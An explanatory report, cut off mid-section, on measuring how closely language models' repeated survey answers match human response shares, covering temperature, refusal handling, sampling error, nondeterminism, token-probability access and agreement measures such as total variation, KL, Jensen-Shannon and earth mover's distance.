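# Model Selection Probabilities and Human Selection Proportions: How Repeated Sampling Shapes Alignment Scores

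## People's answers and a model's repeated answers

Survey researchers measure public opinion by asking many people the same multiple-choice question and reporting the share who chose each option. They can put the same question to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its answer may differ each time, so asking repeatedly also produces a share for each option. Comparing the two sets of shares shows how closely the model's answers resemble public opinion, and papers often report the result as an alignment score. Researchers make this comparison partly to learn whose opinions a widely used system passes on to its users. Researchers and companies would also like to use models as cheap substitutes for survey respondents. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) lists uses that range from pilot studies to replacing human samples entirely.

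In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) put eight questions from two Korean national surveys to GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model. One question concerned whether to protect the environment through stronger penalties and law enforcement or through voluntary efforts by citizens and firms. Penalties received 54 percent of the human answers, but only 18 percent of the model's answers when the prompt did not describe the person who was supposed to be answering. On five of the eight questions, the model always chose the same option, although the human split was never more uneven than 68 to 32. The average gap over all eight questions was 41 percentage points.

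A *run* is one independent call to a model with one question, and it yields one answer. The *human selection proportion* of an option is the share of surveyed people who picked it, such as the 54 percent for penalties. The *selection probability* of an option is the probability that the model picks it in one run, under a fixed prompt and fixed settings. Counting answers over many runs gives only an estimate of this probability. An *agreement score* is any number that measures how close the model's distribution over the options is to the human one. The resemblance between the two kinds of distribution is partly superficial, because thousands of people answered once each, while a single model answered repeatedly.

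### From a prompt to an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt, the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, and a higher logit makes the token a likelier continuation. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

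p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Software then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token.

When a survey question has lettered options and the prompt asks for only a letter, a single sampled token determines the model's answer. Many current models write out some reasoning first, so their answer depends on every token sampled along the way. The selection probability of an option is then a sum over all the reasoning texts that could lead to it.

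To illustrate the arithmetic, this report uses an invented question that asks how much people trust an institution and offers four options. Later calculations use the same numbers.

| Option | People | Model at temperature 1 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 80% | 4.38 |
| A fair amount | 30% | 15% | 2.71 |
| Not much | 15% | 4% | 1.39 |
| Not at all | 5% | 1% | 0 |

The last column gives one set of logits that produces the model's probabilities, ignoring all tokens except the four answers. The exponentials of these logits are about 80, 15, 4 and 1, which add up to 100. Adding the same number to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. In a thousand runs, one would expect roughly 800 answers of "a great deal" and 10 of "not at all".

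Temperature is a setting, T, that divides every logit before the softmax. Since exp(z_i/T) equals exp(z_i) raised to the power 1/T, the new probabilities follow directly from the old ones:

p_i(T) ∝ p_i^(1/T)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after raising each probability to the power 1/T, one still has to divide by the total. At T = 1 the probabilities do not change. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the probabilities in the example become 0.64, 0.0225, 0.0016 and 0.0001 before the division and about 96.4, 3.4, 0.2 and 0.02 percent after it. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely option approaches 1, and software simply picks that option when T is set to exactly 0. The ranking of the options is the same at every positive temperature, but the gaps between their probabilities change, so an evaluator can change an agreement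 score by adjusting the temperature alone.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ_i p_i log2(p_i)

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability. With four options, its maximum is 2 bits, when each has 25 percent. In the example, the people's answers have an entropy of about 1.65 bits and the model's about 0.92. Entropy doesn't depend on which option has which probability, so a model that gave 80 percent to "not at all" and 1 percent to "a great deal" could have the same entropy as the one in the table, though its answers would be much further from the people's.

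Real models can be far more concentrated than this invented one. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) drew 300 answers per question from Google's gemini-2.0-flash at temperature 0.7, on questions from a Pew Research Center survey, and found an average entropy of 0.0161. That is lower than the entropy of a question where just one of the 300 answers differed from the rest, which is about 0.03 bits, or 0.02 with natural logarithms. The prompt may have contributed, since it told the model to answer "as an average adult respondent in the US population", which is arguably a request for the most typical answer.

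### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. When it is given a survey question, its probabilities reflect what tends to follow such a question in the text it learned from. Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual methods of this further training, or post-training, as learning from demonstrations, from comparisons between answers, and from reward signals. Post-training changes the logits, so the same survey question can produce quite different distributions from a base model and its instruction-tuned version. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*,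 Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found the tuned version worse at reproducing a requested distribution in all three model families they compared.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Two papers from 2023 shaped much of how people's answers are now compared with a model's. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 questions in 15 polls. The Pew Research Center conducted these polls between 2017 and 2021 with its American Trends Panel, a standing panel of US respondents. The researchers added up individual answers for the US public as a whole and for 60 demographic groups, using Pew's respondent weights to correct for sampling bias.

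For the model, they gave each question once and read off the probability of each answer letter as the next token (its first-token probability) instead of counting answers. They set the refusal option aside and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. When the answer is a single letter, these are the probabilities that repeated runs at temperature 1 would estimate.

The nine models came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and none matched the US public's answers well. All 60 demographic groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models' answers were about as close to the public's as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change are to each other. The base models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, and to Protestants and Roman Catholics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback came closer to liberal, well-educated and high-income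 respondents. All the models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers a little closer to that group's, but the models still represented some groups better than others.

Further training seemed to make the match worse. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the base model davinci scored 0.792 against political moderates, while text-davinci-003, which was further trained with human feedback, scored 0.705. Santurkar and colleagues attributed much of this drop to text-davinci-003 typically putting more than 99 percent of its probability on one option, often the most common answer among liberals and moderates. The base model ada, which has 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) compared with davinci's 175 billion, scored 0.822 against the same group.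 It is hard to believe that such a small model understood moderate opinion best, so its result is a reason for caution about what a high score means. Santurkar and colleagues present OpinionQA as a way to probe model behaviour and warn against treating it as a benchmark to optimise.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison across countries by computing human selection proportions separately for each one. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Durmus and colleagues tested one model, which Anthropic had trained with human feedback. They ended the prompt with the opening bracket of an answer so that the next token would be a letter, and again read its probabilities directly.

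With no country in the prompt, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers closest to those of people who speak these languages. Naming a country shifted the answers towards that country's opinions, though the result was sometimes a caricature. On whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave 0.8 percent to "morally unacceptable" by default and 73.9 percent when the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer. About 31 percent of Russians had chosen that option.

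The model's answers were also much more concentrated than people's on some questions. It gave a probability of 1.35 percent to the answer that a strong economy matters more than a good democracy, which 41.2 percent of Americans, 48.67 percent of Turks and 83.08 percent of Russians chose. The amount of human-feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. Santurkar and colleagues, by contrast, saw a shift between base and tuned models, but the two results come from different companies' models and different surveys.

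Those models are now outdated, but researchers still use both datasets. *Wrong Together* (2026) takes its human reference from 60 GlobalOpinionQA questions in 12 countries, and Liu and colleagues use OpinionQA to study post-training. (Their agreement score counts only answers that match the majority view of one of two groups, and gives the share of those that match the first group.) The concentration also persists, though its extent varies greatly between models. *CogGym* (2026), which compares human and machine cognition, found that repeated runs at temperature 1 recovered 72 percent of the variability among people for GPT-5.2, 38 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 percent for Claude Opus.

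### What an evaluator has to choose

Two teams can get different scores for the same model on the same question without either making a mistake, because scoring involves several choices, including how to measure the model's answers. First-token probabilities are exact, but the evaluator needs access to them. Counting answers over repeated runs requires only the answers, and it also works for questions that aren't about opinions. *Beyond Averages* (2026) uses this method to compare people and models on whether they buy a product, which brand they choose and how many units they take. An evaluator can also ask the model to estimate the percentage of people who would give each answer, which produces a *described distribution*. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) used both counting and description on 1,680 combinations of a polling question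 and a demographic group. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) includes models that output only a list of probabilities, so there are no answers to count.

Researchers who count a model's repeated answers must choose how many runs to use. The study of Americans' polling answers used 20 runs for each combination, or 33,600 calls in all. Jang and colleagues used 200 runs for each of their artificial test distributions and 50 when they measured how often a simulated respondent repeats an answer to an OpinionQA question. *Prompts to Proxies* used 300 runs.

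The evaluator then needs a measure of distance between the two distributions. Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the order of the options. Durmus and colleagues chose the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores that order. Jang and colleagues report total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares.

Temperature also varies between studies. Jang, Min and colleagues ran their main survey at 0 and repeated it at 1, while *Prompts to Proxies* used 0.7.

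Finally, a model may favour an option because of its place in the list or its letter label. Santurkar and colleagues kept Pew's order in their main analysis because a sequence from "a great deal" to "not at all" carries meaning. Jang, Min and colleagues removed the labels and randomised the order of the two positions.

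## From repeated runs to a selection probability

To estimate selection probabilities by counting, an evaluator first fixes everything that could change them: the wording of the prompt, the version of the model and the sampling settings. The evaluator then sends the prompt N times in separate calls. Each call has to start with an empty conversation, since the model's earlier answers would otherwise become part of the prompt and could influence the next one. Software assigns each returned text to an option, and the estimated probability of option i is the number of runs that chose it, n_i, divided by the number of valid runs:

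p̂_i = n_i / N_valid

The hat on p̂ marks an estimate. If the evaluator shuffles the options between runs, p̂_i estimates an average selection probability over many orders, because each order is a different prompt.

A single-letter answer is easy to assign to an option, but many answers are longer. Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, counted the answers of 28 models to about 1,400 moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and treated "I would choose option A" as equivalent to "A". Their software looked first for the exact answer the prompt had asked for, then for common variations seen in early tests, and then for combinations of the two. They also presented each dilemma in six forms, using three phrasings and both orders of the actions, because a count applies only to the prompt that produced it. For example, a model that always picks the first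 action looks completely certain within each form, but it chooses a different action when the order is reversed.

Assigning answers to the wrong options can badly distort the counts. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, labelled 2,070 model answers to OpinionQA questions by hand and used them to compare several automatic methods. Simple string matching identified the right option in only 55 percent of cases, while a small language model trained on 1,000 of the labelled answers reached 99 percent. More runs don't fix this kind of error, because the software repeats the same mistakes in each run.

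### Refusals and other invalid answers

Some outputs contain no choice. The model may decline to give an opinion, name two options or write about something else, and the evaluator must decide how to count these runs. For the invented question about trust in an institution, suppose that 200 of 1,000 runs return no valid answer and the other 800 follow the model's probabilities exactly.

| Option | Runs | Invalid runs dropped | Invalid runs spread equally | People |
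|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 640 | 80% | 69% | 50% |
| A fair amount | 120 | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Not much | 32 | 4% | 8.2% | 15% |
| Not at all | 8 | 1% | 5.8% | 5% |

Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, dropped invalid answers and divided by the number of valid ones, which gives the third column. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, instead gave every option an equal fraction of each invalid answer, reasoning that such an answer carries no information about the choice. In the example each option gains 50 runs, a quarter of the 200, and the total remains 1,000. If r is the share of invalid runs and K the number of options, the two estimates have a simple relation:

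p_spread = (1 − r) × p_drop + r / K

Spreading therefore mixes the model's valid answers with a uniform distribution, and the more often a model refuses, the more uniform its estimate becomes. Shen and colleagues point out that this never changes which option comes first. But it can change an agreement score considerably. In the example, all four estimates move towards the human selection proportions, although the model's valid answers are the same in both columns. A model that always refused would receive 25 percent for each option and could outscore one that always answered.

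Wang and colleagues found that Llama2-7b-Chat, a small 2023 model from Meta, refused in 51.4 percent of cases on OpinionQA. Applying the spreading rule would have produced about half of the model's estimated distribution.

Dropping the invalid runs estimates the probability of each option given that the model chooses one, which is easier to interpret. But it hides how often the model fails to choose an option, and it leaves fewer runs to count. An evaluator can also keep refusal as a separate category, as Wang and colleagues did, which makes sense when the survey recorded people's refusals too. Under any of these rules, readers need the refusal rate to judge the score.

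### How many runs are enough

Suppose the true selection probability of an option is p. A single run either picks the option or does not, and the variance of this yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p). Over N independent runs the variances add up to N × p(1 − p), and dividing the count by N divides the variance by N². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value:

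SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

| True probability | 10 runs | 50 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.8 points | 7.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 80% | 12.6 points | 5.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 10% | 9.5 points | 4.2 points | 0.9 points |
| 1% | 3.1 points | 1.4 points | 0.3 points |

When the number of runs is fairly large, about 95 percent of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value. With ten runs, an option that the model picks half the time could easily appear to have a probability of 30 or 70 percent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. Sampling noise also tends to increase the measured distance between two distributions, so a model can look less like people just because the evaluator used few runs.

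The standard error formula is misleading for an option that never appears, because an estimated probability of zero gives a standard error of zero. It is more useful to calculate how large the option's probability could be without making its absence surprising. An option with selection probability p has a (1 − p)^N chance of never being selected in N runs. With 50 runs, this chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 5.8 percent, so an option that was never selected could still have a selection probability of several percent. With ten runs, the corresponding limit is about 26 percent.

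A few runs can easily miss an option. In an example from Shen and colleagues, an option with a 10 percent probability has an 81 percent chance of never appearing in five samples at temperature 0.7. This temperature lowers the option's probability before sampling; without that change, the chance of missing it would be about 59 percent (0.9^5). The result also depends on the other options, and it is 81 percent when there is just one other option, with a probability of 90 percent.

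Dividing the logits by 0.7 raises each probability to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. This turns 0.1 into 0.037 and 0.9 into 0.860. Dividing by their total gives the option's new probability:

0.037 / (0.037 + 0.860) ≈ 0.042

One run therefore misses the option with probability 0.958, and five independent runs all miss it with probability

0.958^5 ≈ 0.81

If three other options had 30 percent each, the same steps would give 71.5 percent, because the temperature would then favour the competing options less strongly. More runs make the option more likely to appear, but they don't correct the estimate of its probability. In the two-option case, 71 runs are enough for a 95 percent chance of seeing the option at least once, compared with 29 at temperature 1, but even with a million runs the estimate would settle at 4.2 percent instead of 10 percent.

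Human selection proportions have a sampling error too, and for a simple random sample of n people the formula is the same. At a proportion of 50 percent, it gives 1.6 points for 1,000 respondents and 4.2 points for 140. Polls that weight their respondents usually have somewhat larger errors. When an evaluator subtracts a human proportion from a model's estimated probability, the variances of the two add up:

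SE of the difference = √(SE_model² + SE_people²)

With 50 runs and 140 people, and a selection rate of 50 percent in both samples, the standard error of the difference is about 8.2 percentage points. Increasing the number of runs to 1,000 lowers it to 4.5 points. Most of the remaining error comes from the human sample, so adding more runs would reduce it very little.

Some datasets have far fewer people per question. Pavlovic and Poesio tested OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on whether texts were offensive or abusive, using ten runs per text. In one of their three datasets, most texts had only two or three human judgments. With three judges and a true proportion of 50 percent, the standard error is 29 percentage points. Averaging over many such texts can still give a fairly stable overall score, but the comparison for any single text is very imprecise.

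A larger survey reduces uncertainty about a population, while more runs reduce only the uncertainty about how one model responds to one prompt. Even a thousand runs do not measure how the model would respond to a slightly different wording.

### Variation at temperature zero

Repeated runs often differ even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines traces most of this variation to how servers group requests.

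Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and many of its programs add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can slightly change the logits that a prompt produces. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the logits can change which is more likely.

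Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". After the company replaced the relevant programs with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new versions were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 texts in a separate test with a smaller model.

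For a survey question with a one-letter answer, this variation should matter only when two options are nearly tied. Runs have many more opportunities to diverge when the model writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before answering. The resulting shares are also hard to interpret as selection probabilities because they depend partly on server traffic. The standard error formula requires independent runs, but runs sent at the same moment may share a batch size, which would make them dependent.

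### Reading token probabilities instead

Counting would be unnecessary if an evaluator could simply read off the probability of each answer. Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, named the two approaches Monte Carlo estimation, which counts sampled answers, and log probability estimation, which reads token probabilities, as Santurkar and colleagues did. For the second approach, the estimate for option j is

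p̂_j = (sum of probabilities of tokens for option j) / (sum for all valid options)

Several tokens can stand for one option, such as a letter with and without a space before it. Companies usually return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, and Lee and colleagues worked with the top five. An option outside the top five would get an estimate of zero, even if its real probability was small but positive.

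Lee and colleagues compared token probabilities with counting on a task where people often disagree, judging whether one sentence follows from another. About 100 people had labelled each item, so the researchers drew 100 samples from the model to match. For OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the choice of method hardly mattered. Its average distance from the human labels, where 0 means identical, was 0.330 with token probabilities and 0.334 with counting. For Stable Vicuna, a smaller open model, the distances were 0.328 and 0.504. The two models therefore appear about equally close to people when measured with token probabilities, but Stable Vicuna appears much further away when measured by counting.

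Wang and colleagues examined why the methods disagree. They put 414 OpinionQA questions to six instruction-tuned models, each in ten different option orders, and compared the most likely answer letter at the first token with the option the model chose in its full text. Among Meta's Llama 2 models, the mismatch rate was 66.2 percent for the smallest version and 13.3 percent for the largest. Refusals explained part of the mismatch, because the first-token method can assign a choice to a model that then declines to answer.

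Another cause is an opening phrase. Suppose a model's first token has a 95 percent probability of being "Sure", 3 percent of being A, 1 percent of being B, and 0.5 percent each of being C or D. Rescaling the four letters to add up to 1 gives A 60 percent. That figure describes only the 5 percent of runs that start with a letter. In the rest, the model may choose a different option most often after its opening phrase.

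The format of the prompt can also distort first-token probabilities. When Wang and colleagues included a sample question with "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model gave C the highest first-token probability about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32.1 percent when they just told it to start its answer with a letter. Its full-text answers were spread more evenly, even with the sample question. Telling the models to start with a letter reduced the mismatch between first-token and text answers in five of the six models but didn't eliminate it. *Look at the Text*, a related paper also from 2024, reports that text answers changed less than first-token answers when the researchers altered the prompt, except in Mistral, whose two kinds of answer mostly matched.

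These models are now old, and newer ones follow instructions about format much better. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two situations was morally worse and told them to answer only "1" or "2". The combined first-token probability of the two digits averaged at least 0.98 in every model, and 0.9999 in GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, so opening phrases can hardly have affected these results. The researchers also set the temperature to 1 wherever they used a company's interface, so that the returned values matched the model's unscaled probabilities.

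They had to switch off reasoning, however, and for many current models this changes the behaviour under study. With reasoning on, the selection probability of option i is a sum over the possible reasoning texts r:

P(i) = Σ_r P(r) × P(i | r)

A probability read before the reasoning starts does not account for this sum. One read at the end gives only P(i | r) for the text the model wrote, and this value can be close to 1 even if another text would have led to a different option. An evaluator would still need many runs to learn how often each kind of reasoning occurs.

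Token probabilities can also vary when the same prompt is repeated. Pavlovic and Poesio found that the values for gpt-3.5-turbo varied between calls, so they averaged ten calls, although Wasson and colleagues state that an identical prompt always returns identical values. The batch effects that Thinking Machines described would produce such variation, so it seems safer to check for it than to assume one call is enough.

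### Which models still return token probabilities

Access has become a larger obstacle than accuracy. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, supports neither custom temperature values nor log probabilities, the logarithms of token probabilities that companies usually return. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* extends the restriction to the rest of the family whenever reasoning is on. Users cannot turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they cannot obtain log probabilities from either model. They can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that these models can still return log probabilities. The November changelog entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol does not mention log probabilities.

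For other developers, the evidence comes from outside researchers and is several months older. Wasson and colleagues left out Anthropic's Claude because it does not provide next-token probabilities. Between January and April 2026, they obtained probabilities for the top 20 tokens from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, eight from Grok 4.1 Fast, and five each from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Newer models from these developers may differ. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read its full distribution, as Wasson and colleagues did with Meta's Llama 4.

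Evaluators who want to study GPT-6 Astra or Claude therefore have to count answers across repeated runs, and with GPT-6 Astra they also have to accept the default temperature. They could also ask the model to describe a distribution, but that is a different quantity.

### A worked study: choosing five values out of twelve

Software engineers increasingly use language models to draft and rank the requirements for new systems, so the models' priorities could influence what gets built. *Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) compared the models' priorities with people's by repeating a 2022 survey on the ethics of AI with language models. In the first task, respondents chose the five most important values from a list of twelve, which included fairness, privacy, safety, performance and solidarity. The human answers came from 516 members of a US-representative sample and 140 people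 who work on AI.

The researchers first asked each model to define the values, to check that it had the relevant background. They then ran the prompt 50 times per model at temperature 1, clearing the cache and shuffling the list before each run. Software matched the returned names to the twelve values, allowing for differences in spelling and punctuation, and counted how often each value appeared.

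The main analysis covers eight models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Across their runs, the models included fairness among their five choices 99 percent of the time, safety 98 percent, transparency 97 percent, accountability 94 percent and privacy 88 percent. Human autonomy came sixth with 12 percent.

Each run contributes five picks, so if those five values are always different, these twelve rates add up to 500 percent, and a model that chose at random would pick each value in about 42 percent of runs. The standard error formula still works for each value separately, since a run either includes the value or does not. But the rates do not form a probability distribution over the options, so an evaluator can't put them directly into a measure such as total variation distance. Dividing them by five gives shares of picks that add up to 1, but fairness would then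 have a share of about 20 percent even though nearly every run included it. The rates also don't show which values appeared together. Two values with rates of 50 percent could occur in exactly the same runs or never in the same run.

Yamani and colleagues used two measures that avoid this problem. The first, Jaccard similarity, is the number of values that two top-five lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. The models' list matched the practitioners' exactly, for a similarity of 1. The public's list included performance instead of fairness, so it shared four of six values with the models' list, for a similarity of 0.67.

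The second measure was Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the twelve values by how often each group chose them and compares the two orders, with 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If d is the difference between a value's two ranks, n is the number of values and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

| Model | Correlation with practitioners | Correlation with the public |
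|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| o1-mini | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| o1-preview | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| WizardLM-2-8x22B | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.69 | 0.37 |

All the correlations with practitioners were statistically significant, and none of those with the public were. With only twelve values to rank, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.6 to be significant, so a real but moderate resemblance to the public could have gone undetected.

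The lower ranks are also less reliable than the table suggests. The six rates reported above add up to 488 percent, which leaves about 12 percentage points, or roughly six picks per model in 50 runs, for the other six values combined. One or two picks can therefore decide how a model ranks half of the list. Performance is among these six values, and the public ranked it second. Placing it seventh, a difference of five ranks, lowers a model's correlation by 0.09, while placing it last, a difference of ten ranks, lowers it by 0.35.

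Rank correlation also ignores the size of the rates. People's choices could range from 60 percent for the most popular value to 25 percent for the least and still have a perfect rank correlation with a model whose rates ranged from 99 percent to zero. The study therefore provides fairly good evidence that these models and AI practitioners favour the same five values, but much less evidence about whether the models reproduce how often people choose each one.

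The top five values changed little when the researchers replaced the names of values with synonyms, such as "justice" for "fairness". Seven of the eight models kept the same five, and the eighth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, switched between privacy and human autonomy.

In the other tasks, the models were about as close to the public as to AI practitioners. When they rated the importance of values in medicine, banking, marketing and streaming, their correlations averaged 0.70 with the public and 0.68 with practitioners. When they had to prioritise one value over another, the averages were 0.84 and 0.86. So the finding that the models are closer to practitioners than to the public depends heavily on the first task.

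The results also reflect which models the researchers kept. Yamani and colleagues began with 23 models and tested how consistently each chose its values over 150 runs. They used the 15 with above-average stability in the main tasks, but analyzed in detail only the eight most stable, whose top values matched perfectly across repetitions. They moved the other seven, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to supplementary material. The eight models they excluded from the main tasks included several small ones whose choices they describe as almost random.

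The stability test is a reasonable way to find models whose preferences are easy to reproduce. But it also partly explains why selection rates are close to 100 percent, because a model that varied its choices more would not have passed. The results describe the most consistent models of their time and can't show how concentrated language models' answers are in general. The test is a particular problem for comparisons with human selection proportions, because people disagree about which values matter most, and a model whose runs varied in the same proportions would probably have failed.

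## How two distributions become one agreement score

After estimating how often a model picks each option, an evaluator needs one number for how close those percentages are to the human ones. Several measures are in common use, and the choice between them can affect which of two models looks more like people.

In the formulas below, P is the distribution of people's answers and Q is the model's, with p_i and q_i as their shares for option i. For the invented question about trust in an institution, P is 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent and Q is 80, 15, 4 and 1 percent. Two crude strategies provide comparison scores for this model. A uniform guess gives each option 25 percent, and a "top-option" model always picks "a great deal", the most popular human answer.

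### Six measures

In symbols, *total variation distance* (TV) is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

The gaps in the example are 30, 15, 11 and 4 points. TV is half their sum, or 0.30, because an answer that leaves one option has to go to another and would otherwise count twice. TV is therefore the share of answers that would have to move for the distributions to match, as Imam (2026) puts it in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*. It ignores how far they would have to move, so a misplaced answer counts the same whether it lands in "a fair amount" or "not at all". TV also ignores relative size, so giving 10 percent to an option that 5 percent of people chose counts the same as giving 55 percent to one that 50 percent chose.

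*Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL) does take relative size into account:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i p_i log2(p_i / q_i)

KL divergence measures how poorly Q predicts answers that follow P, and using a base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits. The result depends on the direction of comparison, and in the example it is 0.363 bits from people to model and 0.293 bits from model to people. It becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to any option that some people chose. This happens often with counted answers, because a rare option may not appear in 50 runs. Evaluators can add a small probability to every option, but the score then depends on the amount added.

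*Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JS) avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with their midpoint M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it ranges from 0 to 1 bit. Like TV and KL, it ignores the order of the options. Its values have no simple interpretation. Some papers instead report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which makes a large difference to the score. For the example model, one minus the divergence is 0.92, while one minus the distance is 0.72.

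*Earth mover's distance* (EMD), also called Wasserstein distance, is meant for ordered scales. Let F_P(k) be the share of people who chose one of the first k options, F_Q(k) the same share for the model, and K the number of options. The normalised version is

EMD(P, Q) = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ_k |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, for k from 1 to K − 1

The running totals are 50, 80 and 95 percent for people and 80, 95 and 99 percent for the model. Their differences add up to 0.49, so the average answer would have to move about half a step along the scale for the two distributions to match. Dividing 0.49 by three steps, the longest possible move, gives 0.163.

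EMD treats all steps as equally large, and it is meaningless for options without an order, such as political parties. It can also understate the disagreement when a model picks answers that nobody gives. Suppose people split evenly between the two ends of a five-point scale. A model that always picks the midpoint and one that always picks the lowest point both have an EMD of 0.5, although half the people agree with the second model and none with the first. TV is 1 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

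The example model gets a perfect 1 on *rank correlation*, the measure Yamani and colleagues used, despite exaggerating the leading answer's share by 30 points. *Match on the top option* uses even less information, since it checks only whether the most common answer is the same. Shen and colleagues point out that a model's split between two options could move from 10 and 90 percent to 40 and 60 percent without changing its top option.

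| Measure | Example model | Uniform guess | Top-option model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| KL, people to model | 0.363 | 0.352 | infinite |
| JS divergence | 0.079 | 0.094 | 0.311 |
| Normalised EMD | 0.163 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | undefined | 0.77 |
| Same top option | yes | tie | yes |

Lower is better in the first four rows. The example model and a uniform guess are equally far from the human distribution by TV. The model scores slightly worse than the guess on KL and better on JS and EMD.

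The ranking of the two crude strategies also depends on the agreement score. With 1 − TV, the uniform guess gets 0.70 and the top-option model gets 0.50. With 1 − EMD, both get 0.75. If the score only checks for a match on the top option, the top-option model wins. The uniform guess therefore gets a respectable-looking 0.75 under 1 − EMD without using any knowledge of the question. This may partly explain why the tiny base model ada did so well in the OpinionQA study, which used a score of this kind.

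### When the choice of measure matters in practice

Often the measures broadly agree. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that its main TV trends held under KL, JS and EMD. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, found a correlation of 0.92 between TV and JS across their results. The correlation between TV and rank correlation was only −0.57. (It is negative because a good match means a low distance and a high correlation.)

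A survey of security experts gives a clear case of disagreement. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash, to reproduce the results of an earlier study of 20 practitioners who handle security alarms. Each model generated a simulated group of respondents ten times. Judged by 1 − JS, the models' distributions looked close to the practitioners'. The researchers then scored the same data with chi-square divergence, converted to 1/(1 + χ²):

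χ² = Σ_i (q_i − p_i)² / p_i

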